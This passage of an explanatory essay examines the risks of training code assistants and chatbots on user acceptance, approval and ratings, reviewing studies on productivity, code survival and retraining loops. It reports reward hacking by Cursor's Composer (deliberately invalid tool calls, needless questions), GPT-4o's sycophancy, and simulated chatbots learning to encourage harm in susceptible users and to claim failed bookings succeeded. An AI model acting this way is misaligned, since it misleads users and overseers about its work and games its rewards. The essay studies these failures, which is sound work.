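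The evidence that acceptance ranked the two CodeLlama models wrongly is fairly weak. The difference between 5% and 9% was not statistically significant, and neither was CodeLlama-34b's time saving compared with no AI. GPT-3.5 came first on both acceptance and time. About 80% of the participants were students, the problems took around six minutes each, and all the models are now old. The study shows how acceptance could mislead a company choosing between two models, but three models are too few to show how often it would.

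Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted completions were still in the code, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Completions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the task times. But in Ziegler and colleagues' survey, the survival of accepted suggestions was almost unrelated to productivity, perhaps because the survey asked people how productive they felt, while RealHumanEval timed them.

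### How fast developers were and how fast they felt

How productive people feel can differ greatly from how productive they are. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether the developers could use AI for each task. When they could, most used Cursor with Claude models.

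The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but it had actually added 19%. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with or without AI, but they misjudged how AI affected the time.

Unlike the deferential user, these developers checked the AI's work closely. They accepted fewer than 44% of its outputs, and 75% said they read every line of AI code. All of them said they had to modify the code, and 56% said they often made major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and writing the code unaided. Careful acceptance can therefore go with slower work, because checking and rejecting suggestions takes time. But Becker and colleagues did not test whether developers who accepted more suggestions were faster or slower than the rest.

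The 19% slowdown is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers from the first experiment, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One avoided the tasks where AI saves the most time, those that would take 2 hours with it and 20 without. Lower pay probably also discouraged some people, and those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in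 METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Survey estimates are much higher. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI in early 2026. They typically said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded, and let them work 3 times as fast. METR's own staff, who knew how far the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of value. Those developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points, so the survey answers are not enough to determine the size of the gain.

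AI tools therefore probably speed up experienced developers now, but nobody has measured well by how much. Developers chose to use the tools in early 2025, when the tools were slowing them down, and by the end of that year, when the tools were probably helping, many did not want to work without them. Their willingness to use AI would not have shown whether it was helping them. A company that trains on acceptance relies on much the same kind of evidence.

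### Checks a product can run later

A company cannot run a randomised trial on every suggestion, but it can check what later happens to accepted code. These checks differ in which problems they catch and how much they depend on the user's attention.

| Check | What it catches | How long it takes | How deference affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines kept | Code that someone later removes or replaces | Seconds to months | Unread code stays because nobody has examined it |
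| Edits after acceptance | Errors and poor style that the user notices | Minutes to days | A user who does not read the code does not correct it |
| Passing tests | Wrong behaviour that a test covers | Usually minutes | The user may also have accepted weak tests written by the same model |
| Reverts | Changes bad enough to undo completely | Days to months | Someone has to notice the problem and trace it to the change |
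| Security flags | Known kinds of insecure code | Usually minutes | The scan does not depend on the user, but the user may ignore its warnings |

Checking which lines users keep is easy, but it does little to correct for deference. The careful user from earlier has about 5 bad suggestions in every 100 accepted, and the deferential user has about 18. Suppose a fifth of all accepted suggestions change within a month for unrelated reasons, and that the careful user finds and removes 60% of the bad ones while the deferential user finds and removes 10%. After a month, 78% of the careful user's accepted suggestions are still there, compared with 79% of the deferential user's. These figures are almost the same, although the deferential user accepted bad suggestions at more than three times the rate.

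In the same example, a company might reward only the suggestions that users both accept and keep. For the deferential user, the difference between how often good and bad suggestions earn the reward would rise from 0.11 to 0.16. For the careful user, it would fall from 0.75 to 0.70, because the unrelated changes add noise. Requiring that suggestions be kept helps most with the users who judge least, but their records would still be far less informative than a careful user's.

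Another drawback of counting edits is that people who read code carefully tend to change it more. All of the developers in METR's first trial edited the AI's code, so a reward for unedited suggestions would have counted their work as repeated failures.

Tests depend less on what the user notices. The averaging function from the first example, which fails on an empty list, could stay in a project for years if lists there are rarely empty, but a test with an empty list would reveal the flaw immediately. The hidden tests in RealHumanEval were especially sound because neither the participants nor the models had written them. In ordinary projects, an agent often writes both the code and its tests, and if it overlooks the empty list in the code, it may well overlook it in the tests too.

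Companies also need to report test results as rates. Before code joins a project, an automatic build usually compiles it and runs the tests. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (Nettur, Karpurapu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GitHub and the consulting firm Accenture found an 84% rise in successful builds with Copilot. But a team that went from 80 successes in 100 builds to 142 in 200 would have 78% more successful builds even though its success rate fell from 80% to 71%. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites data on 28 million runs from CircleCI, a company that runs such builds. Activity rose by 59%, while the share of runs that succeeded fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. Those runs include code written without AI, so they do not show that accepted suggestions caused the failures.

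### What became of merged code

Agents often submit their work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project. Merging the request adds the changes to the project, so a merge is a form of acceptance. Several studies published in 2026 followed merged code in open-source projects and compared agents' work with people's.

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests until the end of 2025. When they weighted every pull request equally, an agent's line was about 17% less likely to change at any given time than a person's line in the same project. When they weighted every line equally, they found no significant difference. They show why the weighting matters with an invented example in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add 10 lines each, which nobody touches. In that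 example, 91% of the lines have changed, but only 1% of the pull requests.

Half of the lines that did change lasted more than about 40 days. Microsoft's Copilot teams count retained characters after 30 seconds and 5 minutes, so their counts would miss nearly all of these changes.

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the same researchers (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much such choices affect the answer by comparing agents' and people's code in 88 ways. Code from supervised agents, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than people's code. For Devin, an agent designed to work more independently, the answer depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across projects, Devin's code changed sooner than people's in 15 of 22 analyses when the researchers treated every line as independent evidence, but in only 3 when they allowed for the fact that lines in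 one project often change together. A company that uses code survival as a training reward has to make similar choices, which may affect the result as much as the code does.

Code that survives can also need more corrections. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and found no significant difference overall in how soon lines written by AI agents and by people were changed. But agents' lines received corrections, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Most changes are made for other reasons, such as adding features, so this difference has little effect on survival rates. The size of the difference is uncertain, because Rahman and colleagues found that it depends on how researchers decide which changes count as corrections.

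In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for fixes more directly, by finding later pull requests that were labelled as fixes and edited the same files. Human reviewers and a language model then judged whether each one repaired a problem that the earlier merge had introduced. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merges needed such a repair, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39.

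In their full set of agents' merges, 22.9% had a later fix to one of the same files, but only 4.5% had a confirmed repair. A company that automatically counted every later fix as evidence of a bad suggestion would be wrong about four times in five.

Half of the repairs arrived within a week, which is slow for a training loop. Cursor's five-hour cycle could run more than 30 times in that week. People who missed the first mistake may also have deferred to the agent on the repair and accepted it without reading it. The agent that wrote the original code submitted 69.6% of the confirmed repairs, and an earlier study that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite found no recorded human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests.

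Reverts are clearer evidence of failure than ordinary edits, but they are rare. In Xia and Miller's data, reverts removed agents' lines at a 42% higher rate than people's lines. The plausible range ran from 43% lower to more than three times as high, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The 182 projects did not contain enough reverts over a year to settle that comparison, so a company would struggle to use reverts to judge individual suggestions.

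Security scanners give more results more quickly. Xia and Miller ran one on every change and found 14% more warnings per line of source code in agents' work than in people's, and 51% more warnings that were serious. Scanners recognise only known patterns and raise some false alarms, but their warnings do not depend on whether anyone read the code.

Users' reactions may be a poor measure of security. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, reports on "vibe-coded" changes, in which users leave the coding to the agent. These changes introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.2 times the rate of changes that people and agents wrote together, and 3.8 times the rate of changes that people wrote alone. Yet users objected after roughly 46% of prompts regardless of how they divided the work. The kinds of project may differ, but a company that trained on those objections would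 have had little sign that vibe coding was so much less secure.

None of these comparisons directly tests whether people who accept more get worse results. The closest evidence is Xia and Miller's comparison of projects that merge different shares of pull requests without review. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the rate at which agents' lines were changed, relative to people's, was about 6% higher. This fits the idea that unexamined acceptance leads to more work later. But the result only just reached statistical significance, and the six project characteristics they examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects, even when combined. Projects that skip review may also differ in other ways, such as having fewer experienced maintainers.

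### Rejected suggestions that help

Defenders of acceptance data can reply that these checks, like acceptance, miss much of the help that suggestions give. In LeadDev's *The rise* (2025), Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog notes that a rejected suggestion may have helped a programmer think through a problem. The programmer may also have used the code without accepting the suggestion, like the students who typed out Clover's suggestions by hand.

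This might help explain why CodeLlama-34b saved time despite its low acceptance rate, though the study did not test it. But it is a weak defence of training on acceptance, because the reward would penalise useful hints that users don't accept, as well as crediting mistakes they accept without reading.

A stronger argument is that an accepted suggestion can be a useful start, as Ziegler and colleagues proposed. A rough function that takes two minutes to fix is worth accepting if writing it from scratch takes five. If fixing it takes eight minutes, the user has lost three. In both cases, the log records an acceptance followed by edits. Developers in METR's first trial often accepted code that needed major changes, and they believed they were saving time when they were not.

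Acceptance also stops being evidence that suggestions help when managers set targets for it. Arbel warns that developers may accept more suggestions to look productive. Laura Tacho, chief technology officer of DX, which measures developers' work, told LeadDev that acceptance rate was useful for finding out whether people would use these tools at all. But she advises against using it as a key measure of productivity.

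A company can measure whole tasks instead of interpreting each acceptance or rejection. It can run an A/B test that compares how long users of each version of a model take to produce code that passes independent tests. This counts the help from rejected suggestions and the time spent repairing accepted ones. It works best for tasks with a clear beginning and end, which much professional programming lacks. It also gives one result for each version of the model, while training needs a reward for each suggestion.

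## What models learn when acceptance is the reward

Users should accept more suggestions from a model trained on acceptance, but this can happen without the suggestions getting better. Companies have described what happened when they trained models on real users' reactions, though usually without enough detail for others to check their explanations. Researchers have also tested the idea with simulated users and by scoring suggestions that no user saw.

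### Suggestions that stop early

A model can get more of its suggestions accepted by making each one shorter. Suppose a model can write a seven-line function, and each line has an independent 90% chance of being what the programmer wants. All seven lines are right only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). If the programmer accepts only suggestions that are entirely right, Cursor's simplified reward averages 0.23 for the whole function and 0.65 for the first line alone. A model that offered the function line by line could average 0.65 on each of seven suggestions, but the programmer would have to read seven suggestions instead of one.

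Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts acceptance favours short suggestions. They trained one on the Copilot logs described earlier, giving it only the prompt and the suggestion. They then took known solutions, typically seven lines long, to 164 Python problems. They cut each solution off after every token, producing candidates that ranged from the first token alone to the complete solution. Every candidate was correct up to the point where it ended, so ideally the complete solution would score highest.

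When the prompt contained only a description of the problem, the highest-scoring candidate was about equally likely to end anywhere in the solution. When the prompt also included one to three lines of code, the highest-scoring candidate ended in the first fifth of the solution for over 60 of the 164 problems, compared with about 33 if the endings were spread evenly. For at least 40 problems, the highest-scoring candidate was only the first token, which might be just the word "return".

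No programmer saw these fragments, and nobody trained a code model on the scores. Mozannar and colleagues add that their model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, so its bias towards short text may reflect what Copilot tended to show. Its input was also embeddings of code, lists of numbers that summarise a text, and these may have biases that a fine-tuned language model would not share. Jiang and colleagues, whose data came from another company's assistant, found no significant link between a suggestion's length and its acceptance. But GitHub's engineers came to worry about a bias towards short suggestions after tuning Copilot for acceptance.

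Unlike the simplified version, the reward Cursor uses for Tab also accounts for a suggestion's size and the possibility that the model will jump to another place in the code and suggest more there, according to Jackson and colleagues. The model they trained with it made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users gave both models the same number of opportunities, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to read. This benefit could come entirely from the model learning when not to make a suggestion.

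### Composer's two exploits

Cursor's agent, Composer, learned two ways to avoid a bad reward while the company was training it on real sessions. The first involved tool calls, the instructions an agent issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer began issuing invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

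Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1, and Composer succeeds at a difficult task one time in five. A genuine attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while discarding a broken call has the same effect on the weights as giving it a reward of zero. Training therefore makes genuine attempts less likely, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely even though they never earn a positive reward. Cursor removed this advantage by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

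The second exploit was asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so a risky edit could earn a penalty, but a question could not. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became a worse choice than editing. The share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward function.

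Tab's reward is designed to let the model avoid a penalty in a similar way, by showing nothing, which earns zero. That suits Tab's grey suggestions, which the programmer did not ask for. But someone who has given an agent a task is waiting for the result, and an unnecessary question delays it.

### Exploits as bug reports

Jackson and colleagues expect users' complaints to turn exploits into bug reports, provided that the reward truly captures what users want.

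Composer's exploits only partly fit the claim. Broken tool calls and needless questions both get in the user's way, so users had a good chance of noticing them. But Cursor's monitoring revealed the falling edit rate, and Jackson and colleagues do not say that complaints exposed either exploit. Both exploits took advantage of outcomes that Cursor had failed to penalise, rather than relying on users to approve bad work.

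An exploit that did rely on users' approval would be much harder to find. Suppose an agent stops a program from crashing by adding code that catches every error and ignores it. The program runs, the user keeps the edit, and it counts as a success by both acceptance and persistence. Nobody complains until the ignored errors cause problems elsewhere, perhaps months later.

When users defer to a model, even faults they dislike become harder to detect. If a new version of a model replaced good suggestions with bad ones in 1% of cases, the acceptance rate would fall by 0.75 percentage points among users like the careful one described earlier, and by 0.11 points among users like the deferential one. A company running an A/B test would need about 23,000 suggestions per version from careful users, or about 326,000 from deferential ones, for the fall to equal two standard errors. Cursor has enough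 users for either. But if the new mistakes look better than the good suggestions they replace, the acceptance rate will rise, and the faulty version will do better in the test however much data the company collects.

### Training on hearts

Chatbot companies can also train on explicit approval, such as a thumbs-up. A chatbot user can use an answer without rating it, whereas a programmer has to accept a suggestion to use it. People who respond out of habit or haste will usually skip the rating, so deference inflates approval less than it inflates acceptance. But few people give ratings, and those ratings may reflect an answer's tone as much as its content. Experiments with approval can show how a model exploits people's reactions, but not how often a code assistant would do so.

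*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is the most detailed account with real users. It used the heart that people can add to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart. The team trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one, using a million replies, a tenth of which had hearts. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on paid annotators' judgements, and differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

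| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase, with a plausible range of 19% to 37%, means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. Han and colleagues say their method raises hearts by up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but the version that gained 28% lost 16% on helpfulness. The helpfulness scores came from the annotator-based reward model, not from users.

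The team regarded the extra goodbyes as reward hacking. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, because people often add a heart as a conversation ends. The model trained with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

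The goodbyes probably explain little of the increase. If a goodbye doubles a reply's chance of a heart, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total number of hearts. Most of the rest seems to come from a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. It is hard to say whether the change in tone is an exploit, since people may enjoy talking to a cheerful chatbot. But the reward model sometimes marked down justified refusals, and it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so a cheerful reply could score just as well if it was false.

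Han and colleagues also found evidence in the signal's favour. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts once users had the new version. People who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were somewhat more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. A company can therefore predict quite well how users will react to a new model, but it cannot learn from those reactions whether the answers are true. The researchers suggest that later versions might reward predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness.

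### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model more sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

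Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises an investigation by The New York Times, OpenAI chose this version because people who used it came back more often. The Times also found that the team responsible for the model's tone had called it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI, however, said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

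OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The A/B test more clearly failed, because users' reactions favoured a model that the company withdrew within days. This also makes it harder to treat exploits as bug reports. Users did complain quickly once everyone had the model, but the fault was unusually obvious, and the same kind of feedback from a smaller group had given no warning.

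Flattery may also drive away the people most likely to object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed the flattery, stopped having conversations with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. If a company then trained on ratings of conversations, most of those ratings would come from people who did not mind the flattery.

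### What people approve of and later regret

More recent data from Anthropic suggests that the problem extends beyond one update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for those that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

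In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers also found about 50 instances in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through, often to partners or relatives, and frequently regretted it. One wrote "it wasn't me". Sending a draft counts as an acceptance, so a log that ended when the message was sent would record these cases as successes.

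Sharma and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, so their study shows what such training would reward but not what a model would learn from it. They did test a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. It did not reliably discourage riskier responses and sometimes preferred them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model against a reward model built from people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers. Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a question endorse the user's mistake, but 40% of its highest-scoring answers do. Training that favours the highest-scoring answers will then raise the overall share above 20%. The bias towards short suggestions can arise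 in the same way if short suggestions are overrepresented among those most likely to be accepted.

The training may strengthen sycophancy that the model already has. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier research found sycophancy in models before any such training, although a later check of OpenAI's models did not find it.

### Treating susceptible users differently

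A model can also learn which users it can win over with bad answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on positive or negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and ran repeated rounds of conversation, rating and training.

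In one experiment, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement and the rest rewarded sound advice, the chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and continued to give everyone else sound advice.

A simple example shows why a model can get more reward by treating susceptible users differently. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouragement gets a reward of 1 from them and −1 from everyone else, while sound advice gets the reverse. The average reward is 0.96 for giving everyone sound advice, −0.96 for encouraging everyone, and 1.00 for giving each group what it likes. The last approach beats sound advice for everyone by only 0.04 on average, so the company would barely see the difference in its overall figures.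 But in conversations with susceptible users, the reward rises from −1 to 1, which gives the model a strong incentive to treat them differently if it can recognise them. In the experiment, the model could recognise them from background information about each user, even when that information did not describe the person as gullible.

In a second setting, closer to a coding agent's work, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A coding agent that claimed tests had passed without running them would be doing much the same, and a user who approved its work without checking would reward the false report.

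The researchers then tried to prevent the harmful behaviour. They used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which stopped the booking chatbot from lying about bookings. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they should travel given the weather. Adding ordinary safety examples did little for the chatbot therapist, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve its scores on standard safety tests, so a company relying on those tests could have concluded that it had solved the problem.

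These results depend on how the simulated users behaved, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They got similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters. They did not test the models on real users, partly because repeatedly deploying such models to people could be unethical. But they cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

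No experiment described here shows a code assistant learning to single out deferential users. But an assistant might have enough information to do so, since Jiang and colleagues could accurately predict acceptance from facts about the developer and the project, without looking at the suggestion. If the prompt included similar information, training on acceptance would encourage the model to be less careful with the people who check least.

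### Changing the reward

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and block models that behaved badly, even if users had preferred them in an A/B test. Under this policy, users' reactions are still used in training but have less influence over which models the company releases.

Other companies add rewards or penalties for particular habits. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated sessions, where the reward depended mainly on the quality of the solution. The model still began to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal tool. Cursor watches for such habits during training and adds rewards to discourage them where needed. It also penalises the model for leaving items on its to-do lists unfinished.

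A single reward at the end of a long task can barely reflect small mistakes. When Cursor trained Composer 2.5, it found that one call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid calls hardly affected the final reward. It therefore inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and used the model's response to the hint to guide the correction of that one step. The correction therefore did not depend on a user noticing the error.

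Replacing acceptance with a measure of quality can create the opposite bias. When GitHub trained a completion model with rewards for quality, relevance and helpfulness, early versions wrote completions that were too long and full of unnecessary comments. GitHub then penalised those comments. A company that finds a fault like this in an automatic reward can correct the criteria and score the same completions again. It can also reinterpret users' old reactions, as Cursor did with broken tool calls, but it cannot detect a fault from those reactions alone if users never noticed it.

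## What repeated retraining on user approval does

A mistake that users approve does more damage if each new version of a model learns it from the last. The earlier arithmetic predicts that mistakes multiply only when users accept them more often than good work. Most experiments train a model only once or for a few rounds, so they cannot test this prediction. In *Learning through Discernment*, published in November 2026, Sirisilp Kongsilp retrained small language models every night, in 127 simulated runs that lasted up to a year.

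### Who chooses what the model learns

In 115 of the runs, Qwen3, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, shopped in a simulated online store. It received a request, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and had 15 steps to search, browse and buy. It made 30 attempts a day, and a simulated user reacted to each one. Each night, a judge picked the attempts that seemed good enough to imitate, and the model trained on those. A regular test on 50 other requests scored the model from 0 to 100 on how well its purchases matched what the shopper wanted. The untrained model scored about 13.

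The first experiment compared judges, with five runs for each.

| Judge | Basis for the decision | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | How well the purchase matched the request | 63 |
| User's stated verdict | Whether the user praised the result, with no misreading | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model itself, told the user's reaction | The same, plus the user's words | 23 |
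| No retraining | None | 14 |

The models that judged their own work improved quickly at first. They averaged 55 on day 7, or 45 if they also received user feedback, but every one of them scored lower a week later. Kongsilp then ran five models with user feedback for a year. They peaked at 52 around day 6, had fallen back to their starting score by day 14, and ended the year with an average of 5. A model trained on true outcomes scored 61 on the last day. The decline was similar across four designs for the part of the model that learned.

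Between 17% and 47% of the attempts that the self-judging models learned from had failed. The untrained model failed at least four exam tasks in five, so at first these models were choosing much better than chance. The retraining rule given earlier predicts steady improvement for as long as that lasted, but the models declined, and the study does not establish why. One possible factor is that under every judge except the true outcome, the model got a second try after a rejected attempt, and training taught it to prefer a successful retry to the original. The true-outcome runs therefore differed from the others in more than the judge.

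The models learned little except to finish a purchase. The untrained model bought something in 19% of exam tasks and the true-outcome models in 99% after two weeks, but their purchases matched the requests no better than before. The models that collapsed had almost stopped buying anything. A coding assistant's mistakes are usually subtler than failing to finish a task, so they might spread more slowly, but they would also be harder for users to notice.

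### Polite users

Kongsilp also tried a separate judge, a second small model trained to interpret people's reactions. It saw the request and the user's response but not the result, and it did not change during a run. With simulated users who reacted plainly, the judge approved at most seven attempts per run in two weeks. Even so, the shopping models trained with it averaged 40, compared with 16 for models that judged themselves.

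The next simulated users behaved more like people. Some gave up politely, replied vaguely or moved on without comment. In three of its five runs, a new version of the reader mistook one to three polite give-ups for approval on the first night. In one case, the shopper warmly thanked the model for trying and left, and the reader gave that reaction the top score even though the model had bought nothing. The models in those three runs fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The models in the other two runs reached 55 and 57.

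The final version of the reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and discarded the attempt if not. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. But the added check also reduced the share of plain acceptances it recognised from 70% to 59%. Four of the five models trained with it scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 of the true-outcome models. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

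Even a low error rate leaves a fair chance that a model will train on a failed attempt. The cautious reader misread 1.2% of non-approving reactions as approval, and the previous version misread 5.0%. If 24 of the first day's 30 attempts fail, the chance that at least one passes as a success is about 25% at the lower rate and 71% at the higher one. A single failure mattered because the models trained on at most six attempts on the first night, under all three versions of the reader. Seven of these 20 models learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of the seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything. One misread reaction would matter much less to a company with thousands of sessions per update, but the larger number of sessions would not protect it from a kind of mistake that many users respond to with thanks.

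The four models that the cautious reader had kept near the top then declined. They scored 36 to 44 on day 30 and 9 to 22 on day 60, although only 2% to 10% of the attempts they had learned from were failures. They had about two lessons a day, while the true-outcome models had about 20. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, but the models with the earliest reader had even fewer and mostly kept their gains for two weeks. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would help test this explanation.

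### Users who cannot see the result

In the remaining 12 runs, models handled customer service for an airline and a shop. Another language model played the customer and could read the conversation but not the company's database. The customer could therefore thank the agent for cancelling flights that were still booked.

Before any training, the cautious reader classified 292 of these conversations by how they had ended. It counted 34 as approved, but 20 of those had failed. For the shop, it found approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures, an acceptance gap of 0.44. For the airline, the rates were 6% and 30%, a gap of −0.24. One likely reason is that the right response to some airline requests was to refuse them. Unlike the earlier example of a user drawn to mistakes, who misjudged what they saw, these customers had nothing to judge by, so neither more attention nor a better reader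 of reactions would have helped.

Over 30 days of training, 80% of the conversations the reader selected were failures for which customers had thanked the agent. Models with 1.7 billion parameters fell from completing 23% of exam tasks to 4%, and from 25% of airline tasks to 2%. The smaller models declined less, from 21% to 15%. A programmer who approves an agent's work after reading only its summary is in much the same position as these customers.

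Training on true outcomes did not prevent a decline here either. The larger models fell from 23% to 13% overall. With only three runs for each judge, the difference between 13% and 4% was not statistically significant. About three-quarters of the successes they learned from were airline tasks. Their airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while their score on phone support, which they never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Kongsilp suggests that learning only from successes may narrow a model towards what it already does well. If so, even perfectly accurate approval would need to be balanced across kinds of work.

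### The share of failures among the lessons

In the 97 two-week shopping runs in which a model learned at least once, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to get lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean this pattern always held. The number of lessons predicted the final score less well.

This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures to learn from. It also depends on differences between judges. Without the true-outcome runs, the correlation is −0.61, and among the self-judging models alone it is weak. The first-night comparison is better evidence that bad lessons cause collapse, because all the models were about equally good at that point.

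These models are tiny compared with commercial ones, and a larger model might judge its own work better. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shoppers. The labelling guide for the cautious reader included an example almost identical to the give-up that had misled the previous version, so the cautious reader's success with those shoppers was not an independent test. The results show that a retraining loop can collapse after very few errors, but not how often this would happen in a product with real users.

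### Clinical models that learn from their own predictions

Hospital models can create a similar loop. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. Doctors who believe it may switch from treatment to palliative care, which relieves suffering without trying to cure. If the patient then dies, the hospital's data will make the prediction look correct, and the next version of the model will learn from it. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this loop with records of about 31,000 patients, roughly 10% of whom had died.

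The simulation represents trust as the probability that a false alarm becomes a recorded death, which corresponds to a user's acceptance rate for bad suggestions. The model initially gives false alarms for 20% of the patients who would survive. Out of 1,000 patients, 900 would survive, so there are 180 false alarms. If doctors followed 20% of them, the rate at which the careful user accepts bad suggestions, 36 would become recorded deaths. Added to 100 genuine deaths, these would make up 26% of recorded deaths. At the deferential user's rate of 86%, the figure would be 61%.

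When doctors trusted the model completely, its false alarm rate kept rising with each update. Lower trust slowed the rise considerably. Adam and colleagues also tried letting trust fall as false alarms became more common. This helped with one type of model but not with another. The false alarm rate on old records determined how much the doctors trusted the model, and for the second type that rate fell.

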